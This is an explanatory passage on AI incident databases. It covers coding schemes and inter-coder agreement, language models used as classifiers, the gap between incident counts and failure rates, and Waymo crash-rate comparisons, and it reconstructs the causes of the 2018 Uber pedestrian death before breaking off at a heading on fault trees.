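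He took the airline to the tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, according to the AI Incident Database's *Air Canada* page. The tribunal rejected this argument and found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. The damages were C$650.88, according to Thompson (2024) in *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*, and fees brought the total to C$812.02.

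The table codes the case in all four schemes. The last column shows whether the public record settles the answer.

| Scheme and field | Label | Settled? |
|---|---|---|
| CSET: harmed entity | Jake Moffatt | Yes |
| CSET: harm | Tangible harm event, financial loss | Yes |
| CSET: link to the system's behaviour | Yes | Yes, the tribunal found that he relied on the chatbot |
| CSET: AI system | Unclear | No |
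| CSET: autonomy | Acted with nobody watching | Probably |
| GMF: goal | Chatbot (known) | Yes |
| GMF: technology | Transformer or conditional logic (potential) | No |
| GMF: technical failure | Misinformation generation hazard (potential) | No |
| MIT: entity | AI, or human if an employee wrote the answer | No |
| MIT: intent | Unintentional | Nearly, since the finding was negligence |
| MIT: timing | After deployment | Yes |
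| MIT: subdomain | False or misleading information | A matter of judgement |
| OECD: severity and type of harm | Incident; economic | Yes |
| OECD: relation to the system | Direct cause, human error or overreliance | No |
| OECD: date, country, business function, stakeholder | 11 November 2022; Canada; customer service; consumer | Yes |
| OECD: system version, training data, model | Blank | No |

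Most of the unsettled fields depend on how the chatbot worked, which is not known. If a language model composed the answer, the answer was a hallucination, a fluent statement with no basis in the airline's rules. If the chatbot followed a script instead, an employee had probably written the wrong rule into it or failed to update it. The law firm McMillan points out in *A Word of Caution* that the decision does not make clear whether the chatbot used AI at all. A script is at least plausible, because Moffatt's conversation took place less than three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when airlines had much less reason to use a language model for customer service.

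The tribunal did not need to find out whether the chatbot was scripted, because the airline was responsible for the information on its website either way. But if it was, the case would not be an AI harm under CSET's definition, which does not count a scripted chatbot as an AI system, however well the record establishes the victim and the loss. GMF coders could still record it, because their list of technologies includes "conditional logic".

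The OECD incident monitor's entry on the case, *Air Canada Ordered to Compensate Passenger Misled by Chatbot's Incorrect Fare Advice* (2024), nevertheless states as fact that "the chatbot is an AI system" and attributes the loss directly to its output. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that a language model generates the monitor's labels from news articles. Anyone who filters the monitor for AI malfunctions will find the Air Canada case, with no sign that its classification is based on an assumption.

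Other fields are uncertain because the categories overlap. "False or misleading information" is the closest MIT subdomain, but a coder could defend "lack of capability or robustness", or even "overreliance and unsafe use", because Moffatt did not check the linked page. More facts about the chatbot might not settle which subdomain to choose.

### How far coders agree

If two careful people code the same incidents differently, a count of incidents in each category partly reflects who did the coding. Researchers therefore have two coders work independently and then measure their agreement. The simplest measure is the percentage of incidents to which they gave the same label, but coders who guessed would also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

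kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders sort 100 incidents into tangible and intangible harm and agree on 80. Each uses "tangible" 70% of the time. If they chose at random in those proportions, both would choose "tangible" in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of cases and "intangible" in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, so they would agree by chance in 58% of cases. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52, which means the coders achieved roughly half of the possible agreement beyond chance. On a widely used scale, values from 0.41 to 0.60 are "moderate" and those above 0.80 are "almost perfect".

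Kappa depends on how common each label is. If each coder had used "tangible" for 90 of the 100 incidents, chance agreement would have been 0.82, and the same 80 agreements would have produced a kappa of −0.11, which is below the level expected by chance. In a field such as MIT's "timing", where nearly every recorded incident falls under "after deployment", a handful of disagreements could produce a low kappa.

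Some published agreement figures are very high. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), a study of failures in how people measure AI systems, reports a kappa of 1.00 between its author and an engineer at Meta. But they coded only 20 incidents, and two coders who disagree on one incident in ten would still agree on all 20 about 12% of the time. The engineer had also written related work that the study cites. Several cases were ambiguous despite the perfect agreement. For example, a case in which a model invented legal citations could be classified by its mechanism (hallucination) or its consequence (legal liability), and both coders happened to choose the consequence.

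Training also raises agreement. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) classified 547 reported problems with AI coding assistants. Two new annotators first labelled 100 issues together, then labelled sets of 30 and 39 independently and reached kappas of 0.93 and 1.00 against the main author's labels. This is good evidence that people can learn the scheme from the people who designed it. It doesn't show whether someone using only the written definitions would reach the same labels, which is what matters for a shared database.

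Agreement is lower where coders have to judge harm. In *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), three researchers tagged five AI security incidents. Because they could choose any number of tags, they measured agreement with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of tags two coders share by the number that either of them used. Agreement averaged 0.71, uncorrected for chance. The largest disagreements were about harm, in which two of the researchers had much less background than the third.

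### A language model as the coder

Coding by hand is slow, and annotators have applied the CSET and GMF taxonomies to only part of the AI Incident Database. The MIT AI Incident Tracker instead uses a language model to classify every incident. In the version that Mylius described in 2025, the software called a model twice for each one:

1. In the first call, the model summarised the reports, listed the harms and assigned the MIT causal and domain labels.
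2. In the second, it rated the severity of each harm. It received only the structured list from the first call, because commentary in the original reports had contributed to errors.

The software also stored a short justification for each decision so that a person could look into mistakes. Spot checks suggested that its severity rating differed from a human's by one or two points for about 20% of incidents.

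MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) later reported a more formal test. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently coded 10 incidents, using the same instructions as the model and no outside information. They then discussed their differences and agreed on a label for each field. The researchers compared eight models' labels with these agreed labels, using the reviewers' agreement before the discussion as the baseline.

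The reviewers' agreement, which served as the baseline, was low. For ratings with a natural order, the researchers measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalises a three-level gap far more than a one-level gap. The reviewers scored 0.31 on the severity of harm and 0.56 on the risk level under the EU's AI Act. The severity score may be low partly because each incident is rated for ten types of harm, most of which will not apply, so chance agreement is high.

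Several models matched or beat the baseline on severity, domain and causal labels from the start. Results were much worse on the EU risk level, where four of the eight models agreed with the consensus less often than chance would predict. The researchers had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 examine the models' reasoning and suggest five clarifications to the instructions. With all five clarifications, Opus 4.6 matched or beat the baseline on every taxonomy. It was also the most consistent model, giving the same answer on repeated runs 94% of the time, compared with 69% for the least consistent.

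The researchers' conclusion that a model can approach the reliability of expert reviewers is plausible, but the pilot is weak evidence for it. They wrote the clarifications in response to errors on 10 incidents and then tested them on the same incidents, so the final scores are probably higher than the model would get on new ones. With only 10 incidents, one changed answer moves the percentage agreement by 10 points for labels with one rating per incident.

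The baseline, which is the agreement between two reviewers, is also easier to beat than it seems. The reviewers' consensus keeps every label they already shared, so each reviewer will usually agree with it more than with the other reviewer. A model can therefore agree with the consensus more than the reviewers agree with each other, but less than either reviewer agrees with the consensus.

MIT plans a larger study in which it will hold back some incidents for testing. The pilot's severity scale covered ten types of harm, and MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* now lists 13, including psychological harm. On the website, MIT advises readers to treat patterns in the data as indicative.

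### Categories drawn from 202 incidents

Many taxonomies come from literature reviews, company policies or regulations, and may omit unanticipated problems. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) started from incidents instead. Its researchers took privacy and ethical cases from 2023 and 2024 in the AIAAIC Repository and kept 202 after screening. Two of them read each report line by line, created codes independently, and met weekly to resolve disagreements and merge overlapping codes.

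The resulting classification has 13 types of incident, grouped by the stage at which they arise. An incident can belong to more than one type, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Stage | Share of incidents | Examples of types |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 14% | Reusing personal data to train a model; biased or false training data |
| Deployment | 31% | False or unexpected behaviour; data breaches; bypassed safeguards |
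| Application | 61% | Fake images and impersonation; unlawful or problematic tools |
| Communication with users | 5% | Unclear terms of service; public figures sharing misleading AI content |

Coders also record the cause, the responsible entity, the consequences and who disclosed the incident. The causes fall into five groups: technical, developer, human, organisational and governmental. Of the incidents, 12% had a technical cause such as a hallucination or bias, while 34% had a human cause, often deliberate abuse. Developers and the organisations using AI disclosed few of the incidents.

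These categories are more precise than MIT's for assigning responsibility. MIT's "human" category covers a fraudster, a careless developer and a police force that buys an unsuitable system, while the 202-incident taxonomy separates all three. In the Air Canada case, a coder could use it to distinguish a fault in the model from the airline's failure to check its chatbot, but would still need to know which had happened.

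The percentages depend on how the repository's volunteers used two labels, "privacy" and "ethical". From an initial 622 reports, the researchers selected the 210 that had either label. They then read 20 of the reports without those labels and found that 12 also met their own definitions. If that proportion held for the rest, the selection left out more relevant incidents than it included. The researchers saw no new themes in the 12, so the list of types may still be fairly complete.

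### One standard or several

The argument for a single standard is that incompatible records cannot be combined. Hoffmann and Frase noted in 2023 that the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC both reported steep growth in incidents but very different totals, probably because they defined harm and collected reports differently. Perset and colleagues want countries to agree on a format before they set up reporting schemes, since converting records afterwards would be costly. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) proposes a common scheme for one sector.

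The AI Incident Database has supported having several taxonomies since it launched its first. McGregor (2021) wrote in *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents* that reasonable parties can have good reasons to classify an incident differently, so the database leaves each taxonomy to its contributors. Sidhu and colleagues also defend having several. They argue that taxonomies can coexist if they are used to answer different questions, whereas conflicting legal definitions cause trouble because a definition determines who must report.

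The Air Canada case suggests using a standard for the basic facts and separate taxonomies for interpretation, which would keep most of the benefits of both approaches. All four schemes can share the date, the victim, the type of loss and the chatbot's task, and recording these in four formats gains nothing. The schemes differ over what counts as AI and what caused the error, and requiring a single answer to those questions would only hide the uncertainty. CSET's framework already works somewhat like this, since organisations can adapt its categories as long as they document the changes and can map them back to the common core.

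A standard also has to stay usable as technology changes. Sidhu and colleagues point out that under a taxonomy of methods written before transformers, the design behind today's language models, most incidents would now be classed as "other". Adding a category fixes this, but the old and new figures no longer match because coders who lacked the new label will have filed similar incidents elsewhere. GMF is the most vulnerable of the four schemes to such changes because one of its three parts is a list of technologies.

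Categories of harm tend to last longer than categories tied to a particular technology. People lost money to bad advice before chatbots existed, and "financial loss" will still apply to whatever replaces chatbots. But categories of harm also change, as the three additions to MIT's severity scale show.

Language models make it easier to revise the categories, because they can reclassify the whole archive after each change. MIT intends to do this with its newly chosen model and revised instructions. The same model will then have labelled every incident, but trends published from the old labels may disappear or reverse even though the incidents themselves have not changed. Researchers will be able to tell that relabelling caused the difference only if the tracker keeps the old labels alongside the new ones.

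## Counting incidents and estimating failure rates

Reports in the AI Incident Database rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and the count for the first ten months of 2025 had already exceeded the 2024 total, according to Booth (2026) in *TIME*. The rise may partly reflect more frequent failures, but people are also using AI systems far more, and journalists are paying more attention.

Telling these apart requires a failure rate, which is the number of failures divided by the exposure. Exposure is the amount of use in which failures could have occurred, such as miles driven or searches run. Companies rarely publish exposure figures. Driving is the main exception, but only one large operator of driverless cars releases them.

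### How a count can rise while the rate falls

Suppose a chatbot gives 100 harmful answers in a million conversations one year and 150 in three million the next, so its failure rate halves. If journalists wrote about a tenth of the harmful answers in the first year and a fifth in the second, the number of incidents in a database built from news stories would triple, from 10 to 30.

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests how closely a press-based count tracks actual events. It compares the AI Incident Database's self-driving incidents from January 2019 to February 2025 with collision reports from California, which requires companies testing self-driving cars to report every collision within ten days. The database recorded at most four incidents in a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two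 series was 0.12, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Shifting one series by up to six months to allow for late news coverage didn't produce a statistically significant correlation either.

The mismatch arises partly because the database's series also includes Teslas under human supervision and a few incidents outside California. Even so, a reader could have learned almost nothing from the database alone about when collisions rose or fell.

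Abraham and colleagues found that, over the four years with mileage data, the number of incidents stayed flat while incidents per million miles fell. They attribute the number of incidents to more driving rather than greater danger. That is plausible, but the fall in the rate was not statistically significant (p = 0.27), so it is weak evidence that the cars became safer.

Failure rates are harder to estimate for deepfakes because nobody knows how many people make. As a proxy, the researchers used the number of stars that programmers had given to eight popular deepfake projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code. After they adjusted for this and for Google searches, the rise in incidents began in March 2022, about a year before the raw count began to rise sharply. That date depends on the proxy, and stars measure programmers' interest, which may have little to do with how many fake videos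 scammers produce.

Press coverage can also generate more press coverage. In February 2026 Atherton wrote on the AI Incident Database's blog that deepfake fraud was "now a default business model". Abraham and colleagues note that four days later *The Guardian* ran a headline about deepfake fraud on an industrial scale and called the blog post a study. The database's editors acknowledge that they add many scam incidents because scams are prominent in the press (AI Incident Database, 2026).

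The OECD tries to correct for media attention by also showing incidents as a percentage of AI news. Its monitor lists about 19,565 incidents and hazards. They seem to be getting more coverage, but their share of all AI news has fallen. This percentage is a useful check on the raw count, but it isn't a failure rate, because the amount of news about AI is a poor measure of how much people use it.

Late entries are a smaller problem. For self-driving cars, the average delay between an event and its report was 170 days. A chart of incidents by the date they were added therefore partly reflects how active the editors were, and a chart by the date they happened always undercounts recent incidents.

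### Fraud and the mix of incidents

Percentages can mislead in the same way as totals. In the MIT AI Risk Repository's incident tracker, the largest domain is "malicious actors", with 35% of all incidents and 57% of those from 2025. Of the 426 incidents in this domain, 329 involve scams or targeted manipulation. "AI system safety, failures and limitations" comes second with 22%. The same two domains are the largest on the tracker's current page, where about half of all incidents are still labelled intentional.

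These shares depend on the decision to include misuse. A database limited to malfunctions would have hardly any fraud. The figures imply a total of roughly 1,200 incidents. If the editors left out the 426 involving malicious actors, system failures would rise from 22% of the total to about 34% of the remainder, even though no system behaved differently.

Trends in the shares need the same care. MIT reports that the share of incidents due to "lack of capability or robustness" has fallen each year since 2021. AI systems may be becoming more reliable, but the share would also fall if other kinds of incident increased faster. For example, if these failures rose from 40 out of 100 incidents to 60 out of 300, their share would halve even though their number grew by half. Systems that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of reported incidents, which is enough to reduce every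 other category's share.

Some kinds of harm rarely appear in incident databases. The AI Incident Database (2026) added incidents 1471 to 1618 from May to July 2026, and its editors put only five under employment, pricing and profiling. Software probably harms job applicants more often than this count suggests, but applicants are much less likely than victims of a deepfake scam to find out that they were harmed.

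The classifier can also change the figures. An earlier version of MIT's page put 35% of incidents in the EU AI Act's high-risk class, and the current version puts 26% there. New incidents may explain some of the drop, but relabelling could also explain some of it, because the EU risk level was the field on which language models did worst in MIT's pilot.

### One incident or many

Sidhu and colleagues list as open problems whether repeats of one failure count as one incident or many, and how to count harm that one model causes across separate deployments. The AI Incident Database files close repeats as variants of a single incident, which keeps its catalogue readable but unsuitable for calculating failure rates. For example, if a translation system makes the same biased error in 5,000 of a million translations, its failure rate is 0.5%, but dividing the database's one incident by the million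 translations would give a rate 5,000 times too low.

Counting news reports instead of incidents also changes comparisons between technologies. In the data that Abraham and colleagues used, self-driving cars had about a quarter as many incidents as deepfakes (75 compared with 296) but about half as many news reports (565 compared with 1,114), because a crash attracts more articles than a scam does.

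Reviewers can avoid much of this by recording both how many distinct faults they found and how many times each one occurred. Engineers need the list of distinct faults to decide what to repair, but a failure rate should be estimated from the number of occurrences, because that number is divided by exposure, which includes every use of the system.

### Estimating what two databases both missed

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and catching a second batch. If a tenth of the second batch have marks, the first catch was probably about a tenth of all the fish. The same reasoning works for two incident databases. If the first has n₁ records, the second has n₂, and m incidents appear in both, then:

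total ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose the databases have 600 and 400 records and share 30. The first database contains 30 of the second's 400 incidents, or 7.5%. If it contains the same proportion of all incidents, there were 600 / 0.075 = 8,000 in total. Together the databases contain 600 + 400 − 30 = 970 different incidents, so about 7,030 are in neither.

With so few matches, chance greatly affects the estimate. Twenty matches would have given 12,000, and 40 would have given 6,000.

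The method assumes that being in one database doesn't make an incident more likely to be in the other. AI incident databases break this assumption because they draw on the same press coverage. Suppose there were 8,000 incidents, but journalists covered only 2,000, and the two databases drew their 600 and 400 records from those. The expected overlap would be 600 × 400 / 2,000 = 120. The formula would then give 2,000, which is the number of incidents in the news, and miss the other 6,000.

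Unrecognised duplicates, by contrast, inflate the estimate. If the databases shared 60 incidents but the researchers spotted only 30 because the titles and details differed, the formula would give 8,000 instead of 4,000. Different admission rules also inflate the estimate by reducing the overlap.

Both problems appear in real data. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) combined the AIAAIC Repository (2,249 records in June 2026) with the AI Incident Database (1,505). It found that 20 incidents in the first and 16 in the second had "agent" in the title, and that six of these were in both. The formula gives an estimated total of about 53 incidents, of which the databases contain 30.

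A broader search for failures of AI agents returned 979 records, but the researchers found only 29 duplicates among them. With these numbers, the formula gives a total of between 7,100 and 7,500. The proportion of shared records fell from 20% in the narrower search to 3%. Incidents with "agent" in the title may be unusually famous, so that both databases recorded them, or the comparison of titles and descriptions may have missed many duplicates in the larger set. The search also used a list of products taken from AIAAIC, which would favour that database's incidents. Wang and colleagues wanted a varied set of cases and did not estimate the total. That was sensible, because nobody can tell from these figures which bias is larger.

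### Crash reports for automated vehicles

Regulators can reduce these problems by requiring companies to report incidents. Since 2021 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, has required crash reports under its Standing General Order. The order covers driver-assistance systems and automated driving systems (ADS), which perform the whole driving task within set limits. The reporting requirements are narrower for driver-assistance systems.

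The early versions of the order caught almost everything. A company had to report any physical contact with its driverless car, however slight, and one report describes a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. An amendment that took effect on 16 June 2025 raised the bar. According to NHTSA, a company must now report a crash if the ADS was in use within 30 seconds of it and the crash led to any of the following:

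- a death, or a person going to hospital
- a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user
- an airbag deployment or a tow-away
- certain kinds of property damage

A crash that causes only property damage must be reported if the company expects the damage to exceed $1,000, if the ADS car was the only vehicle involved, or if the ADS car struck another vehicle or object. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* gives the example of another driver bumping into a driverless car, which no longer has to be reported if the damage is under $1,000 and nobody goes to hospital. Reports on the most severe crashes are due within five days. The old limit for fatal crashes was one day, according to FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025). Reports on less severe crashes are due by the 15th of the following month.

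NHTSA explained in a May 2026 notice that the amendment also ended most duplicate reports, in which two companies filed on the same crash. The exemption for minor bumps removes another common kind of report, because a driverless car is usually the one that gets hit. Filings would therefore be expected to fall after June 2025 even if the cars drove exactly as before.

Raw totals from the order are a poor measure for other reasons too. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) reduced 3,773 filings up to August 2026 to 2,668 distinct incidents by removing old versions, duplicates, crashes in parking lots and crashes in which the ADS was not engaged. Companies also fill in the form differently. Waymo, the largest robotaxi operator, enters "None" as the driver of a driverless car, while its former rival Cruise entered "Remote", so a researcher who selects "None" gets a sample that is almost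 entirely Waymo. Tow-aways are a poor sign of severity because operators tow cars that cannot resume driving themselves, even after a minor crash. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the automated vehicle needed a tow and 159 in which the other vehicle did.

The order doesn't require companies to report mileage, so Jang could compare only the mix of crashes. Single-vehicle crashes made up a smaller share of crashes for driverless cars than for human drivers, between 0.19 and 0.56 times as large depending on the definitions. Without a crash rate per mile, we can't tell whether this is because driverless cars rarely hit objects such as poles or because other drivers hit them so often that single-vehicle crashes are a small part of the total.

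### Waymo's crash rates

Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage, so researchers can calculate a failure rate. Two recent publications compare Waymo's vehicles with human drivers. Waymo's *Safety Impact* page covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026 in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The other is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US car insurers fund. It compares about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same urban areas.

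| Study | Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Humans, per million miles | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% (85–99%) |
| Waymo | Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Waymo | Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Teoh and colleagues | Crash a person would report to police | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% (60–75%) |
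| Teoh and colleagues | Non-fatal injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% (68–89%) |

Waymo shows its intervals as error bars on charts. The intervals in the Waymo rows here are approximate. They are calculated from the crash counts that Waymo's figures imply (about 3, 80 and 183) and treat the human rate as exact. They reflect only chance variation in those counts, and an error in the human benchmark could be larger than any of the intervals.

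Waymo's staff did the first comparison, using a method they had published in a peer-reviewed journal (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, which covered 56.7 million miles). The second comparison is more independent, but it relies on Waymo's own mileage figures, and Waymo's page quotes the institute's chief research officer under the heading "Waymo Safety Research Partners".

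Teoh and colleagues also found large differences between cities. Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but that figure means little because it is based on two crashes. Waymo cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did. They were also rear-ended 40% less often, though the interval for that estimate just includes no difference.

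### Objections to the comparison

Critics say the average human driver is a low standard because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Waymo replies that it wants to know how its cars affect safety on the roads as they are now, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Teoh and colleagues consider it legitimate to compare the cars with either average drivers or sober, attentive ones, and add that beating human drivers doesn't by itself make a car safe.

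The age of the human-driven cars explains very little of Waymo's lower rate of insurance claims, though critics also complain that its new cars are compared with old ones that lack automatic braking. Swiss Re, a reinsurance company working with Waymo, tested this with claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general. Compared with the newest human-driven cars, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

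Unreported crashes are a more serious problem. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) says that human drivers fail to report around half of all crashes and a third of those with injuries, whereas a company risks penalties for leaving one out. The two studies handle this in opposite ways. Waymo raises the human rate for injury crashes, assuming that 32% go unreported. Removing that correction lowers the human rate from 3.77 to about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's advantage from 82% to about 74%. Waymo doesn't correct the human rates for airbag deployments and serious injuries, which probably makes its cars look slightly worse than they are.

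Teoh and colleagues instead reduced the count of driverless crashes. They read 736 reports, from Waymo and other operators, and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. They coded only 22% as reportable, including the doubtful cases. These judgements are subjective, but some evidence supports them, since the police were involved in 68% of the crashes coded as reportable and 16% of those coded as not reportable.

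The disagreement about road mix is the hardest to settle. Busy city streets have more crashes per mile than quiet suburbs, and Waymo's cars spend much of their time on busy streets. Nearly half of the Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues analysed happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or lower, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. Both studies leave out freeways. Waymo weights the human rate towards the areas where its cars drive most, while Teoh and colleagues use the average for each whole urban area.

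The choice has a large effect in San Francisco, where Waymo puts the human rate of injury crashes at 6.71 per million miles and Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. The correction for unreported injuries accounts for a factor of about 1.5. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from geography, since the city centre is much denser than the urban area around it. The lower benchmark understates the safety benefit of Waymo's cars if Waymo's weighting is right, but Waymo's page overstates it if the weighting overcorrects. The cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco on either benchmark, 90% fewer on Waymo's figures and 76% fewer on the institute's, but the size of the advantage is much less certain than the narrow intervals suggest.

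Neither study can adjust for time of day, because the human mileage data don't include it. Analysts also object that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). That is a good reason not to apply the results to rural highways or other companies, and Teoh and colleagues warn against doing so.

Many robotaxis are empty, which also complicates injury figures. About half of the Waymo cars in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted had nobody inside. Jang found that 28% of driverless crashes across all operators involved an injury, compared with 66% for human drivers. The driverless figure rose to 44% when the car had passengers, so empty cars explained about 42% of the apparent gap in severity. Fewer injured people is still a benefit, unless the empty trips add enough traffic to cancel it out.

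### Deaths and the rule of three

Deaths are so rare that a fleet may drive for years without one. No deaths doesn't mean no risk, but it does limit how high the risk could plausibly be. The limit comes from a short calculation:

1. If the true rate is r deaths per mile, the chance of none in n miles is e^(−rn).
2. That chance is 5% when rn is about 3.
3. So if n miles pass with no deaths, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/n. With any higher rate, there would have been at least a 95% chance of seeing a death.

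According to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), the United States has had about 1.1 to 1.4 road deaths per 100 million miles driven since 2014. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is lower, a self-driving fleet would have to drive between 214 million and 273 million miles without a death.

Even a fleet twice as safe as human drivers would probably fail this test. Human drivers would average three deaths over that distance, so the fleet would average 1.5 and have only a 22% chance of causing none. After one death, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, which raises the required distance to between 340 million and 430 million miles.

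The 50 million miles that Teoh and colleagues studied included no fatal crashes, so the upper bound on the fatal crash rate is 6 per 100 million miles. Human drivers in the same places were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 per 100 million. The result is therefore compatible with Waymo being safer, equally safe or considerably more dangerous. A fleet with the human rate would have had a one-in-three chance of recording no fatal crashes over the same distance. Waymo's 271.3 million miles are a larger sample, but its headline category combines deaths with serious injuries, so the formula cannot be applied to them directly.

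The rule also assumes that the risk stays constant. But engineers update the software and send the cars to new cities, so miles driven by an old version are weaker evidence about the current one.

If testers hold 3,000 conversations with a chatbot and find no harmful answers, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about one in a thousand. At that rate, a service with ten million conversations a day could produce 10,000 harmful answers daily. The bound holds only if the service's users ask the kinds of things the testers did.

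## Finding the causes of a single incident

On 18 March 2018 a Volvo SUV that Uber was using to test its automated driving system hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's test operator was in the driver's seat, streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of a 20-month investigation, covers the last seconds before impact and Uber's decisions over the preceding months.

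Few public reviews of an AI incident are this detailed, and researchers have used the crash to compare methods of finding causes. Depending on the method, investigators working from the same facts could name the operator, the software or Uber's management as the main cause.

### Securing the evidence

Investigators first need to find out which version of the system was running, because a company can change its software within days. The SUV ran version 2018.071.3pl of Uber's driving software, as did Uber's other Volvos of that model. For a chatbot or an agent, the equivalent record would include the model version, its instructions and settings, and the tools it was allowed to use. Sidhu and colleagues also recommend keeping a company's register of the risks it had assumed and its record of design changes after release. They warn that logging user data threatens privacy, since attackers can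 sometimes identify people even in pseudonymised records.

Investigators then compare sources, since any one of them may be wrong. The NTSB checked the data from Uber's system against data from Volvo's own recorders, which had saved between 8 and 15 seconds around the impact, and found that the two sets agreed.

The operator's account was less reliable. She said that her personal phone had been in her purse and that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash. The tablet's log showed no interaction at that time. A camera inside the car had filmed her taking a phone out of a backpack and putting it in the centre console. Her streaming account played a show from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m., and the crash happened at 9:58.

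### Building the timeline

With the evidence secured, investigators put every source on one clock. This is a shortened version of the NTSB's timeline:

| Seconds before impact | The car's software | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman; the software labels her a vehicle | |
| 5.2 | Lidar, a laser sensor, detects her; the label becomes "other" (an unknown object) | |
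| 4.2 | Labels her a vehicle again | |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between "vehicle" and "other" | |
| 2.6 | Labels her a bicycle | |
| 1.5 | Labels her "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her | |
| 1.2 | Labels her a bicycle directly in the car's path; suspends braking for one second | |
| 1 | | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and starts to slow the car gradually | |
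| 0.02 | | Takes the wheel |

The car was travelling at 39 mph when it hit her, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

The software had detected the woman in good time, but every time it changed her label it discarded the record of where she had been. It therefore handled her as a series of new objects as she walked steadily across the road, and at first treated most of them as stationary. When it kept a label long enough to predict her movement, it predicted that she would travel along the next lane, as a vehicle or cyclist would. Uber's engineers had not designed the software to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

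They had added the one-second suspension because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The operator was supposed to take over during that second, but the software gave no alert when the suspension began. Afterwards, the software would brake hard only if it could avoid the crash without exceeding 0.71 g (71% of the acceleration due to gravity). Otherwise, it would slow the car gently and sound an alert.

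### Replaying the event

A timeline shows the order of events but not which of them contributed to the harm. To find out, investigators check each possible cause with the but-for test that database editors use to decide which incidents to admit. They change one condition, replay the event as closely as they can, and see whether the harm still occurs.

| Condition changed | How it was tested | Result |
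|---|---|---|
| The operator watches the road | Sight lines and braking tests at the scene | She has 2 to 4 seconds to see the woman and react, probably enough to avoid the crash |
| Volvo's emergency braking is on | Simulation by Volvo | No collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement; impact below 10 mph in the other three |
| The car runs Uber's software from September 2018 | Simulation by Uber | The car recognises a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and avoids her |
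| A second operator is in the car | No test | Unknown |
| Uber has a dedicated safety department | No test | Unknown |

Both simulations came from companies with an interest in the result. Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, and its pedestrian function was designed for speeds up to 43 mph, about as fast as the car was going. But when Thatcham Research, a British organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with the same model of car and a dummy pushing a bicycle, the car either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed. Uber's simulation is weaker evidence, because by September 2018 its engineers knew exactly which situation the software had to handle.

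Removing the one-second delay alone would probably have changed little. By a rough calculation from the NTSB's speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the woman when the delay began, and would have had to brake at about 0.85 g to stop in time. That was above the software's limit, so without the delay the car would only have begun to slow gently a second earlier. Police found that the car could brake at about 0.92 g on that road. If the delay, the limits on braking and the rule against braking hard just to soften a crash had all been removed, the car would have hit her much more slowly, if at all. An investigator who tested these settings one at a time could therefore wrongly conclude that none of them was a cause.

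The but-for test also identifies several causes without ranking them. An attentive operator, Volvo's braking or better software would probably each have prevented the death. The test works poorly for organisations, because nobody can observe what would have happened if Uber had had a safety department in 2017. Investigators use more structured methods for combinations of causes and for decisions made far from the crash.

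### Fault trees

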